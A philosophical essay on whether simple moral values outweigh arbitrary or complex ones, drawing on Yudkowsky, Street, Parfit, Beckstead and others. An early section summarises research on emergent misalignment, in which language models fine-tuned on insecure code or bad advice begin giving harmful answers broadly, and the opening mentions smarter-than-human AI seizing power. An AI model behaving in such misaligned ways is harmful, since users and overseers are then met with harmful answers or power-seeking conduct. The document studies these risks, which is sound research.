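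*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* considers whether this could work with machines whose motives are strange. Image classifiers can be reliable enough for practical use even though they make errors no human would make, and the essay suggests that AI systems with alien motives might similarly be safe enough. But it also says it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human machines with strange motives to turn down chances to take power. If people have to do this at all, it recommends moving quickly to some other arrangement.

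### What bad training does to good conduct

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about how good conduct is organized inside them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Qirun Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and others have since produced it with bad medical advice and in several other ways.

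The effect would make sense if a model represented good conduct compactly, with something like a single setting that training can push either way. If good conduct were thousands of unconnected rules, teaching a model to break one should leave the rest intact. Some researchers reported evidence of a shared setting. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of change in those numbers. According to Li and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets had very similar directions of misalignment, with cosine similarity mostly above 0.8 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones).

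Li and colleagues dispute that this holds in general. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, in twelve combinations. They then asked 822 questions that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and had another AI model score how evil each reply was. Replies tended to score as more evil when the original model's representation of the question was closer to its representations of the harmful training examples. The correlation between this distance and the evil score averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the correlation from whichever layer of each network gave the strongest one, so the figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the score of a single reply. The automatic scores also correlated only moderately with human ones, at about 0.6.

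If a single setting controlled good and evil, fine-tuning should have affected distant questions more than this. The directions also depended on the data. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of about zero. Removing the insecure-code version's direction from the medical version increased misbehaviour. Instructing a model to act evil did not produce a similar pattern with distance, which counts against the popular explanation that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character.

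The evidence for one compact representation of good conduct is weaker than it first seemed, though a model might have several that each cover a range of similar situations. Even a single one wouldn't make human values simple, because it would be short only in that it relies on everything else in the model.

Li and colleagues list training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, among the kinds of training that cause emergent misalignment, although these tastes aren't harmful in the ordinary sense. In one model, the direction produced by this training had a similarity of 0.80 with the direction produced by training on bad medical advice. When the team rewrote the same tastes as computer code, the similarity fell to −0.12. Changing only the format of training data in this way reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%.

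The examples are only weak evidence about the effects of removing ordinary tastes, because they taught models odd ones instead, and the link to conduct depended heavily on format. Still, Dai's premise depends on people being able to give up a taste without affecting the values they keep. In a machine that learned tastes and morals together from the same text, training a taste away might also damage its conduct. If so, a plan that dropped some tastes would be less likely to succeed than one that kept them all, and safety would be no reason to choose it.

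## What makes a value arbitrary, and whether that lowers its weight

Dai also argues that tastes such as those for salt and sugar are accidents of history. This argument doesn't depend on safety. To assess it, we need to know what is wrong with a value being accidental, or arbitrary, and people use "arbitrary" for at least four different complaints.

### Four complaints about a value

- A value is contingent if people would have had a different one had their history gone differently.
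- A value is rare if few of the minds that could exist would share it.
- A value is unprincipled if it treats two cases differently when they don't differ in any relevant way.
- A value is ungrounded if nobody can give a further reason for holding it.

One of these complaints can apply to a value when the others don't. A woman's devotion to her husband is contingent, since she might never have met him, but she could give many reasons for it. The desire for power is probably common among possible minds, yet someone who wants power for its own sake may be unable to give a reason. A voting age of 18 excludes someone who is one day younger for no relevant reason, although there is a good reason to draw the line somewhere.

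In August 2008, Yudkowsky proposed that a claim feels arbitrary when we expect claims of its kind to come with a justification and can't find one. If someone puts the probability of life on Mars at 6.203 × 10⁻²³, we want to know where the digits came from, but we don't ask that about "less than 1%". The taste for salt fits this account. Nobody asks for a justification of it at dinner, but once someone proposes to write it permanently into the goals of a machine that will rule the future, people want a reason, and there doesn't seem to be one.

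No terminal value serves a further end, so lacking one can't by itself separate good values from bad ones. Someone who keeps asking why suffering is bad will soon run out of answers too. A value can still get support from fitting a person's other convictions. The wish for suffering to end explains why people object to torture, famine and cruelty to animals, whereas the taste for salt explains hardly anything else that people care about. Whether this support is a sign of truth is a separate question about simplicity.

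### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's parable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that eats, mates and trades only so that it can build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones. Everyone agrees that heaps of 23 and 29 are correct. A leader named Biko once built a heap of 91 different gemstones, and his followers copied it with pebbles. Later generations decided that he had been wrong and scattered even the original. Two countries fought a nuclear war over whether heaps of 1,957 were correct. The war ended when a philosopher put a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, which persuaded both countries to stop building heaps of 1,957.

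The pebble-sorters can't say what makes a heap correct, but a reader can work out that correct heaps contain a prime number of pebbles. Heaps of 91 (7 × 13) and 1,957 (19 × 103) are therefore incorrect. Nobody knows why the pebble-sorters care about correct heaps, though Yudkowsky suggests that sexual selection might have run out of control after an accident a million years earlier.

The pebble-sorters' value is contingent, presumably rare and, as far as any human can see, ungrounded, yet its description is about as short as a value's can be. It is also principled, because the difference between 91 and 97 is a real mathematical one and the pebble-sorters apply it consistently. One commenter thought the analogy with human morality was strained because the basis of morality is presumably much more complicated than "prime numbers = good". Another said they hadn't noticed the primes until they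 read that comment. So even an outsider may see only a mass of intuitions in a very compressible value.

A value that is both complex and well grounded is harder to find, because if every detail has a reason, the reasons might all follow from one short principle. Fairness in blaming people is a plausible example. A fair judge considers whether someone meant to cause harm, knew the facts, was a child, acted under threat, had been provoked, or had promised to be careful. People can defend each of these distinctions and the exceptions to it. Philosophers have looked for a formula that covers them all but haven't agreed on one. A utilitarian might answer that the distinctions are only useful ways to prevent suffering. If that is right, fairness in blame is a means, and the terminal value it serves is simple. But anyone who thinks it is wrong to punish an innocent person, even when doing so would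 prevent suffering, has a reason to reject that answer.

| | Seems well grounded | Seems arbitrary |
|---|---|---|
| Short description | Less suffering | Prime-numbered heaps |
| Long description | Fairness in blaming people | One person's exact sense of which jokes are funny |

An argument against arbitrary values therefore isn't automatically an argument against incompressible ones. It would count against the pebble-sorters' passion but not against fairness in blame.

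### Pain on future Tuesdays

The philosopher Derek Parfit invented another simple value that seems arbitrary. He imagined a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit thought the preference irrational because the fact that a pain falls on a Tuesday is no reason to care less about it.

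The exception adds only about three bits to a description of the man's values, enough to pick out one day of the week for a listener who already knows the calendar. Suppose another man tosses a coin for each day of the year and is indifferent to pain on the dates that come up heads. His list takes 365 bits, yet his indifference seems no more or less foolish than the first man's. Both men's values are flawed because they are unprincipled, and a longer description doesn't make that flaw worse.

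Sharon Street defended the Tuesday man in a 2009 paper, and Chappell (2009) reports her defence and replies to it in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. Street distinguished two ways to imagine him. He might be indifferent only in advance, so that when Tuesday begins he regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation. In that case his earlier and later selves conflict, almost as if a different person took over his body each week. Or he might be indifferent on Tuesdays too. If so, Street argued, he would meet the pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals and wouldn't really suffer from it. She concluded that his preference no longer looks insane once we imagine him in this much detail.

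Chappell objects that this man isn't the one Parfit had in mind. If he were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. His preference might therefore depend on how the pain feels, which is a good reason for it. To test whether he cares about the date itself, Chappell offers him a choice between two sessions in a machine that produces experiences. The Wednesday session would cause moderate suffering, while the Tuesday session would cause intense suffering and, if necessary, convince him that it was Wednesday, so that his usual calm wouldn't reduce it. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about his suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

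The reply shows that the case bothers people because the man distinguishes between experiences that feel exactly the same. But it doesn't prove that he is mistaken, since someone who thinks that reasons come entirely from a person's own attitudes can accept that the man is very strange and still deny that he is wrong.

Most people who like salt don't have this fault, because they care about how food tastes, and salty food tastes different from bland food. Their preference would be unprincipled if, for example, they wanted salt only in food cooked by people whose names begin with M. So the complaint that most clearly discredits the Tuesday man doesn't apply to Dai's own examples. It applies much better to someone who cares about the suffering of neighbours on one side of a river but not about the same suffering on the other.

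### Dai's ten origins

The list that Dai posted under Yudkowsky's essay on fragility sorts human values by the kinds of beings that are likely to have them. It has ten entries:

| Where the values are likely to arise | Dai's examples |
|---|---|
| All intelligent beings and optimization processes | Power, resources |
| Creatures with roughly human brain power | Boredom, knowledge |
| All creatures that compete to evolve | Reproduction, survival, family and tribe |
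| Evolved creatures that can't copy their minds | Individual identity, fear of death |
| Evolved creatures that can't directly trigger their own rewards | Pain, pleasure |
| Creatures that reproduce sexually | Beauty, status, sex |
| Intelligent creatures that reproduce sexually | Music, art, literature, humour |
| Intelligent creatures that can't directly prove their beliefs | Honesty, reputation, piety |
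| Creatures from a peculiar environment | Salt, sugar |
| Creatures with a particular history of random drift in genes or culture | Mozart, Britney Spears, particular religions |

Dai originally used the list to predict that, if Yudkowsky was right about a single AI taking over, only the values in the top row were likely to survive without special effort. On this reading, the lower rows show which values most need protecting if people want to keep them, but not whether those values deserve protection.

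The list roughly measures how common a value is among possible minds and how particular a history it needs, so it combines rarity with contingency and contains no information about the other two complaints. It would be a bizarre ranking of importance. Power and resources would come first, although most people want them mainly as means, and reproduction, about which Dai had doubts, would rank above pain and pleasure. The order doesn't match length of description either, since salt is far simpler than literature or humour but ranks below them, near the bottom.

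Someone might still think that a value is more respectable if very different kinds of minds would share it. One of Yudkowsky's readers took this idea furthest in 2008 by proposing to value whatever an agent needs to achieve any other goal. Every intelligent being would have some use for such things. But accumulating resources seems pointless if a civilization never spends them on anything it wants for its own sake.

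Dai's willingness to change his taste for salt may have little to do with its being an accident, since the taste matters little to most people and they could easily enjoy something else as much. To test whether being accidental makes a value matter less, we need an accidental value that is important and hard to replace, such as a father's love for his daughter. If he had met someone else at a party, he would have had a different child and loved that child instead. Thinking about this doesn't usually make him love his daughter less, and he would refuse a pill that transferred his love to a more interesting child. The power-hungry person's desire, by contrast, is common to nearly all intelligent beings, yet many people would gladly see it disappear. In these cases, being accidental doesn't seem to affect how much a value matters.

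### The argument from contingent origin

Dai gave his remarks about salt as a personal reaction, but there is a more general argument behind them that philosophers call a debunking argument. It tries to show that a belief or value loses its support once we see what caused people to hold it. For salt, the steps might be:

1. People value salt because of the conditions in which their ancestors lived.
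2. Those conditions would have produced this value whether or not salt was worth valuing for its own sake.
3. If a cause would have produced a value whether or not it was worth having, the fact that people have the value is no evidence that it is worth having.
4. Nothing else supports valuing salt for its own sake.
5. So people have no good reason to think that salt is worth valuing for its own sake.
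6. A value that people have no good reason to think worth having should get less weight.

In 2011, the philosopher Guy Kahane reduced arguments of this type to a causal premise about where a belief came from and an epistemic premise that this source doesn't track the truth. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees shows why such arguments are often persuasive. The room may well be at 20 degrees, but someone who learns that the thermometer is stuck can no longer use its reading as evidence.

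The argument works poorly against tastes, however, because a taste needn't involve a belief about what is valuable independently of anyone's preferences. Someone can like salt without believing that it would be worth valuing if nobody liked it, so the second step removes support that the taste never had. Similarly, a psychologist's explanation of why a joke made you laugh doesn't show that it wasn't funny to you. Moral convictions are more vulnerable, because someone who thinks that cruelty is wrong usually means that it would be wrong even if everybody enjoyed it. The argument is therefore strongest against some of the values that Dai wanted to protect, and weakest against his own examples of accidents.

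The last step also needs defending, because debunking gives people a reason to drop particular values only if it lowers some more than others. Suppose the argument is sound and halves everyone's confidence in every value they hold. If each value's weight also falls by half, humour still counts for as much relative to fairness as it did before. A defender of simple values therefore has to show that debunking affects those values less than arbitrary ones.

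### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have after reflecting. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.

As evidence, Street lists judgements that are widespread across times and cultures. People think that they have a reason to do what will help them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay a kindness. Creatures who believed the opposite would have run off cliffs and attacked their young. She adds that chimpanzees seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food. She thinks genes shaped our more basic tendencies, which then shaped our considered opinions without genes fixing those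 opinions. If humans had evolved more like lions, males might feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and human morality would probably look very different. Street calls these evolutionary claims speculations, though she thinks their outline is fairly certain.

A realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the independent truth about value. If there is no relation, our values could match that truth only by luck, and most of them are probably mistaken. Street argues that careful reflection won't correct them, because people can only test some of their values against others. If natural selection distorted all of them, the values people use for testing are distorted too.

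Another possibility is that natural selection favoured ancestors who could recognise the truth about value. This is a scientific claim, and Street thinks there is a better explanation. Ancestors who took a kindness as a reason to return it tended to cooperate, and cooperating helped them have descendants. That explains why the judgement spread, whether or not it is true. Her explanation needs fewer assumptions because it doesn't mention independent truths about value.

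Pain is the most important case for simple values because its badness is the most likely exception to Street's evolutionary argument. Street asks what a realist means by pain. If the word refers to a certain sensation, whether or not anyone minds it, evolution easily explains why people think the sensation is bad. An animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants. If pain is by definition a sensation that the person having it is inclined to stop, then its badness depends partly on that person's attitude, which realists deny. Either way, the wish for suffering to end is no better justified by its origin than the love of one's children.

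Some of her critics answer that realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel never denied this. They read these realists as holding that pain is bad whatever anyone judges about it, while allowing that a sensation must be disliked to be pain. This reply seems fair, but it doesn't favour simple values in particular. If disliking a sensation can help to make it bad, enjoying one, such as the taste of salt, can help to make it good.

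Street adds that a similar dilemma arises for any cause that heavily influenced our values and that scientists can explain without mentioning truths about value. Culture and upbringing may be such causes. If they are, a value doesn't escape the dilemma just because it came from Roman law or a grandmother instead of from genes.

### An exemption for universal benevolence

In 2012, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to use this kind of argument to support one simple principle, universal benevolence, which they took from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. It requires each person to regard the good of anyone else as mattering as much as their own. Sidgwick thought this principle was evident to reason, but he was troubled because egoism, the view that people should pursue their own good, seemed equally evident to him.

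De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggested that evolution can break the tie between egoism and equal concern for everyone. Evolution favoured creatures that cared about themselves, their relatives and those who might repay them, which explains why people believe in egoism and family loyalty whether or not those views are true. Caring equally about strangers who will never repay you would probably leave you with fewer descendants, so natural selection is unlikely to have directly produced the conviction that you should. De Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed that people reached it by reasoning. The ability to reason evolved because it was useful, but people who had it could then discover things that didn't help them reproduce, such as higher mathematics.

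If this argument works, it supports something close to the view that simple values matter more, because it would lower the weight of many particular attachments but not of a short impartial principle.

Kahane answered in 2014 that the strategy defeats itself. Universal benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To apply the principle, they have to add a belief such as "suffering is bad", which evolution explains as easily as it explains love for one's children. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, it discredits this one too, and the principle no longer gives any guidance. If people can defend the belief that suffering is bad despite its origin, they may be able to defend loyalty to their families in the same way.

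De Lazari-Radek and Singer's side could reply that the two cases differ, because anyone in agony learns directly that it is bad, whereas nobody experiences directly that their own child is owed more than another. This is probably their best reply, but making it means giving up the idea that a value's origin decides its standing, since the reply relies on how suffering feels to show that it is bad. People could likewise say they know directly from experience that amusement and the taste of food are good.

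The argument may also apply beyond ethics. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a Harvard course, describes a common response to Street. Evolution shaped people's judgements about what they have reason to believe as well as what they have reason to do. If her argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it seems to refute realism about reasons for belief too, which many philosophers find absurd. Street thinks the argument can be extended in this way, though she doesn't do so in her paper. The response is another reason to think that debunking is hard to limit to just a few tastes.

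### Values that are merely ours

Another reply is that human values are accidents, but that this is not a criticism of them. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on fragility argued that one set of values matters more to an agent only because those values are the agent's own, and that people who refuse to prefer their values to a murderer's will have no basis for objecting to him. On this view, simple and idiosyncratic values have the same standing, because both belong to us and nothing else gives a value standing.

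Yudkowsky thought that humans and pebble-sorters, an imagined species that values prime-numbered heaps of pebbles, aren't disagreeing when they seem to argue about what is right. When humans say "right", they refer to things like happiness, freedom and mercy. The pebble-sorters' word, which he wrote as "p-right", refers to prime heaps. Both species could agree that saving a child is right and isn't p-right. He therefore said that he chose the human perspective because it is right, not because it is human. He also denied that human morality is arbitrary, since it would be arbitrary only by the pebble-sorters' standard, which he saw no reason to care about.

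Some readers complained that the position looked like relativism, because a pebble-sorter could give the same speech with the words swapped. The symmetry is real, and it means Yudkowsky can't offer a pebble-sorter a reason to adopt the human standard. But it doesn't show that people are making a mistake when they use their own standard, because any judgement about which standard to use must rely on some standard.

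A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] The Bedrock of Morality* suggested that human morality differs from the pebble-sorters' values because it approximates objective, mathematical truths about how agents can achieve well-being and cooperate, just as human counting approximates truths about numbers. This is a reasonable explanation of why many species might develop something like fairness. However, the pebble-sorters also track a mathematical truth, which numbers are prime, and they track it rather well. Someone would put well-being above primes only if they already cared about well-being. Cooperation is useful to nearly everyone, including the pebble-sorters, as their nuclear war showed, but its usefulness only makes it valuable as a means.

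If Yudkowsky is right about what "right" refers to, it covers the details of human values as well as the broad principles. He wrote that laughter is probably much rarer in the universe than mercy, and he thought a galaxy with sympathy but no humour would be a little more boring. So he didn't treat the rarity of humour as a reason to value it less. He also didn't say that such a galaxy would be worthless, which fits his view that only some losses destroy all value.

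### What a realist and an anti-realist should conclude

A realist thinks that people can be wrong about what is valuable however carefully they reflect, so a value's origin can matter as evidence of whether it is correct. How much it matters depends on how the realist answers Street. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the claim that our moral attitudes track moral facts and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed. David Enoch proposes an explanation of the match between values and truth that doesn't rely on tracking. If survival is at least somewhat good, and evolution inclined us to value what helps us survive, then many of our values will be roughly correct even though evolution didn't select for correctness. Critics object that he assumes one of the values in question to defend the rest. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's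 realism avoids Street's dilemma because it doesn't need a tracking relation, but that it faces a different Darwinian dilemma.

None of these answers gives more support to values with short descriptions. Tracking and Enoch's explanation would both most strongly support the values that helped people survive and cooperate. These include loyalty to one's family and a sense of fair exchange, and they can be very detailed. A realist who finds every answer inadequate has to doubt that suffering is bad, along with every other claim about value.

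A realist can make a more modest claim about salt. Perhaps enjoyment is good and its source doesn't matter. Salt would then deserve a place in the future for as long as people enjoy it, but nothing would be lost if they came to enjoy something else just as much. This may be the best case for Dai's remarks, since he imagined replacing his tastes with more interesting ones. However, the argument depends on salt being replaceable, not on our taste for it having an accidental origin. It also wouldn't extend to a friendship if friends matter to each other as particular people and not only as sources of enjoyment.

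An anti-realist such as Street thinks that what is valuable for people depends on their own attitudes, usually those that would remain after being tested against one another. She can accept any explanation of where those attitudes came from. In her account, nothing was valuable before life began, and value appeared because creatures that valued certain things tended to survive. Learning that a taste is an accident therefore doesn't lower its weight, since every other value began as an accident too.

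People can still be wrong on this view. Street's example is a man who thinks it is acceptable to treat someone worse for belonging to another group. If he would give up that judgement after considering everything else he believes, it is mistaken by his own standards. Similarly, a person who dislikes having their desires shaped by evolution may want to lose their craving for sugar once they learn that it evolved. In that case, the craving's origin lowers its weight, but only for that person.

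Dai seems to have been such a person about salt, at least a little. His reaction is a fact about his values, so it gives another anti-realist no reason to feel the same way. Anti-realists must also accept the uncomfortable consequence that someone like Caligula, if he valued torture and his attitudes were perfectly coherent, would have reason to torture people. A coherent pebble-sorter would likewise have reason to turn a galaxy into heaps. Others could still have every reason to stop them.

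## Whether simplicity is a sign of moral truth

Debunking arguments give simple values no special protection, but Occam's razor might support them. When two scientific theories fit the same observations, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, and philosophers call this preference Occam's razor. If it also works in ethics, a moral theory that gives weight only to happiness and suffering is more plausible at the outset than one that adds humour, friendship and the taste of food. People who are unsure which theory is right would then have more reason to protect happiness than humour.

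This argument assumes both that simple moral theories are more likely to be true and that a simple theory will give more weight to simple values. Someone could accept either assumption and reject the other.

### Why simplicity helps in science

Philosophers often appeal to simplicity without explaining what it has to do with truth. Huemer (2009), in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*, reviews four explanations of why simplicity helps in science. He finds that none of them supports physicalism, the view that minds are physical, or nominalism, the view that there are red things but no further thing called redness. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, notes that in 2015 Elliott Sober also reached a negative conclusion about simplicity in philosophy. Huemer doesn't test the explanations on ethics, where they give more mixed results.

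Scientists who prefer simple theories have made many successful predictions, which is one reason to think the preference is reliable. Moral philosophers have no comparable record. They haven't agreed on a body of results, and no moral theory has had a success like the discovery of Neptune, which Urbain Le Verrier proposed to explain oddities in the orbit of Uranus.

Another explanation relies on arithmetic. The number of things a theory can posit has a minimum, zero, but no maximum. The probabilities of all the degrees of complexity must add up to 1, so they have to shrink towards zero as complexity grows, as in the series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8. Huemer thinks this is irrelevant to physicalism, which isn't a step in any such series. Moral theories do seem to form one, because a theory could have one basic duty, or two, or any larger number. But the probabilities only have to shrink eventually. Someone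 could consistently think that seven basic duties are likelier than one, although we would want a reason for favouring seven.

Complex theories also far outnumber simple ones, so each complex theory tends to get a smaller share of the probability. Suppose someone divides 20% of the probability equally among ten simple moral theories and the other 80% equally among a million complex ones. Each simple theory then has a probability of 2%, and each complex one 0.00008%. The most probable theories are simple, but the truth is four times as likely to be complex. As Huemer points out, people can prefer simple theories without believing that the world is simple.

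Suppose three quarters of the complex theories, and none of the simple ones, count friendship as valuable for its own sake. The probability that friendship has this value is then 60%, even though every theory that includes it has a probability below one in a million. Someone who preserved only what one of the most probable theories values would leave out friendship, and that theory would have a 98% chance of being false.

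Huemer favours an explanation based on risky predictions. If your lamp and computer go off at the same moment, the cause could be a power cut, or a burnt-out bulb together with a computer crash. The power cut is the better explanation because it implies that both go off together, whereas two separate faults could have happened at any two times. But if you left both on, went away for six months and came home to find both off, two separate faults are more probable. A power cut is still the simpler explanation, but it would have to have started shortly before you arrived. Once we have counted how well an explanation predicts the evidence, its simplicity doesn't make it any more probable. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, argues more generally that the simpler of two theories isn't always the more probable when other things are equal.

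If moral judgements are the evidence, a short rule such as "do whatever minimizes suffering" makes very risky predictions because it leaves hardly any room for adjustment. It would get strong support if people's judgements matched it, but they don't. Most people think a doctor mustn't kill a healthy patient to give five others the organs they need, even if that would reduce suffering overall. Defenders of such a rule therefore have to argue that some of these judgements are mistaken.

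### Fitting a curve to moral judgements

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argues that moral philosophers face the same problem as a scientist who draws a curve through measurements, a point he credits Robin Hanson with first showing him. Each measurement contains some error. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point, but it then fits the errors too and usually predicts new points badly, which scientists call overfitting. In ethics, the measurements are people's judgements about cases and principles, and the curves are moral theories. Beckstead means this literally, not as an analogy.

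He expects large errors for several reasons. People in the past confidently held views about slaves, women and religious dissidents, many of which now seem appalling. Psychologists have found many biases in ordinary judgement. Philosophers have also shown that some seemingly obvious convictions about population size contradict one another, so at least one must be false.

An example shows how the expected rate of error affects which rule we should trust. Suppose a woman has judged ten cases in which somebody wants to break a promise. The rule "break a promise only to prevent serious harm" agrees with nine of her judgements. In the tenth case, she thought a man could break a promise to a rich neighbour because keeping it had become inconvenient. A longer rule, which adds "or when you made the promise to a rich person", agrees with all ten. In a new case, her brother has promised a rich colleague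 a lift to work but would rather stay in bed. The short rule implies that he must drive the colleague, and the longer one implies that he needn't.

Let e be the probability that any one judgement is wrong. The two rules differ over one of the ten judgements, which the longer rule fits, and this multiplies the odds in favour of the longer rule by (1 − e)/e. Against this, the exception could have concerned any of perhaps a hundred features, such as the neighbour's age or the day of the week. So suppose that the short rule was 100 times as probable as this particular longer one before she judged any cases. If one of the two rules is right, the results are:

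| Probability that a judgement is wrong | Odds, short rule to longer rule | Probability that the brother must drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10% | 11 to 1 | 92% |

If she almost never makes mistakes, she should accept the exception, but if one in ten of her judgements is wrong, she should treat the one that doesn't fit as a mistake and tell her brother to get up. Beckstead argues that the same is true of moral theories in general, and that the more error we expect, the more we should rely on what seemed probable beforehand.

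More cases of the same kind might not help her. Suppose she has judged three promises to rich people and excused all three men. If her errors are independent and occur one time in ten, the longer rule becomes about seven times as probable as the short one. But if one grudge against the rich would have produced all three judgements, together they count for no more than the first, and the short rule is still 11 times as probable as the longer one. Beckstead compares this to rereading a compass that has been set to point slightly away from north, which doesn't correct the error. So he thinks several different kinds of counterexample should worry a theory's defenders much more than many versions of the same one.

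The result in this example depends heavily on the figure of 100. Someone who thought the two rules equally probable at the start should prefer the longer one by 9 to 1, even with errors one time in ten. Beckstead argues that people who already consider simple moral theories more probable at the start should give that advantage more weight, but he doesn't claim to have shown that simple theories deserve it. He notes that Thomas Nagel and Larry Temkin doubt that simplicity is worth much in moral philosophy.

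In *Moral Overfitting*, Powers uses Kant as a historical example. Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means applies to everyone, yet he accepted that husbands were superior to their wives. Someone could reconcile the two by adding an exception for marriage. Powers suggests that Kant could have become suspicious of such an exception because it was ad hoc, even if he couldn't see that it was unjust. The exception would also have led to further errors by implying that unequal incomes and an unequal place in public life were acceptable. Even so, Powers treats simplicity only as a tiebreaker between otherwise equally good theories, because a more complex theory may explain more.

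McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, objects to the comparison with science. Scientists have good evidence that simplicity protects them from random noise, but unreliable moral and other philosophical intuitions usually result from systematic bias, which simplicity doesn't reduce. If a scale adds two kilograms to everything, a straight line may fit its readings perfectly and still be wrong throughout. Similarly, in a society whose members all revere their ruler, "obey the king" may fit nearly every moral judgement. This is a serious objection to using simplicity as a general cure for moral error, but Kant's case suggests that simplicity can still help when a bias affects only some judgements, because the bias then shows up as an exception to a rule that people otherwise accept.

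Like debunking, the method has little force against tastes, because a man who laughs at a joke isn't estimating a hidden quantity that he might get wrong. He can be wrong, though, if he claims that his amusement ought to count in decisions about the future. Beckstead similarly concedes that if morality depends on people's idealized preferences, past moral error may have been smaller than it looks, although he would count it against such a view if it couldn't explain how people went so wrong.

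### Ross's case for fitting the facts

In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, W. D. Ross says that it matters more for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. He rejected two simple ways to settle conflicts of duty. Kant held that duties such as keeping a promise may not be broken even to relieve distress. G. E. Moore and Hastings Rashdall held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought that you should break a promise to meet a friend to help the victims of an accident, but not just because doing so would produce slightly more good.

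His alternative was a list of prima facie duties, such as keeping promises and showing gratitude. Each always counts in favour of an act, but another duty may outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* explains that he regarded the moral convictions of thoughtful, educated people as the data of ethics, much as sense-perceptions are the data of science. He thought that many generations of reflection had made these convictions very sensitive to moral distinctions.

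Aristotle is a problem for this view, since he was as thoughtful and educated as anyone and still defended slavery. But errors in moral judgments don't justify accepting a theory just because it is short. Average utilitarianism, the view that we should make average welfare as high as possible, takes one line to state. Derek Parfit imagined a hell full of people in agony, and a second hell with the same people plus many more who suffer slightly less. The theory implies that the second hell is better, because its average welfare is higher. Beckstead agrees that this is very strong evidence against the theory, since people are confident that adding miserable lives is bad, and those who liked the theory had mainly been thinking about happy lives.

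Ross's theory isn't an example of incompressible morality either. His list of duties fits on half a page. He left weighing them in particular cases to judgement, because he didn't think it useful to look for exceptionless rules about what to do overall. If morality does take millions of bits to describe, most of them might describe how much each thing counts in each situation, with only a few needed for which things count.

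### Whether moral truth has a pattern

Moral particularists reject even Ross's modest principles. Jonathan Dancy, who has done most to develop the view, argues that a consideration can be a reason for an act in one case and a reason against it in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. The fact that it is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all, depending on the context. If every consideration works this way, no list like Ross's can be right.

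Not all particularists deny that moral principles exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version of particularism may be that moral thought doesn't depend on principles. On this view, principles are "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need and might even lead that person into error.

A rule can cover reasons that vary with context. For example, the rule "funniness counts in favour of a remark unless the remark would humiliate somebody" lets funniness count in some cases and not in others. To show that morality can't be codified, a particularist has to argue both that reasons vary with context and that the list of such conditions never ends.

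Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, replied that an endless list would make moral words impossible to learn. They begin with a woman who hears that somebody has broken a promise and thinks that this was wrong. She then learns that it was necessary to save a life, and changes her mind. Finally, she learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her first view. Each change of mind follows a new piece of descriptive information, meaning information that she could state without moral words. The rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

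1. Whether an act is right depends on its descriptive features, so two acts that were alike in all of them couldn't differ in rightness.
2. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, the word "right" would stand for an endless list of unrelated cases.
3. People learn the word from a limited number of cases and then apply it to new ones.
4. Nobody could do this with an endless list of unrelated cases.
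5. So right acts have some pattern in common.

The first step isn't enough by itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides generally agree that an enormous list pairing every possible situation with a verdict wouldn't count as a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant information and wouldn't explain anything. The argument depends on the limits on what people can learn.

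Those limits are generous, however. If forty yes-or-no features of a situation can affect what is right, they combine to give about a trillion kinds of situation, and a list of verdicts without any pattern would take about a trillion bits. A child who heard one moral verdict every waking minute for eighteen years would hear about 6.3 million, which carry at most 6.3 million bits of information. The child couldn't learn the list, but might learn a pattern that takes six million bits to describe, and inborn tendencies could supply more. Such a pattern would compress the list more than 150,000-fold but still be far too long for anyone to write down from memory. So if the argument is sound, it refutes the claim that morality has no pattern at all, but a morality that finite people can learn may still be very complex.

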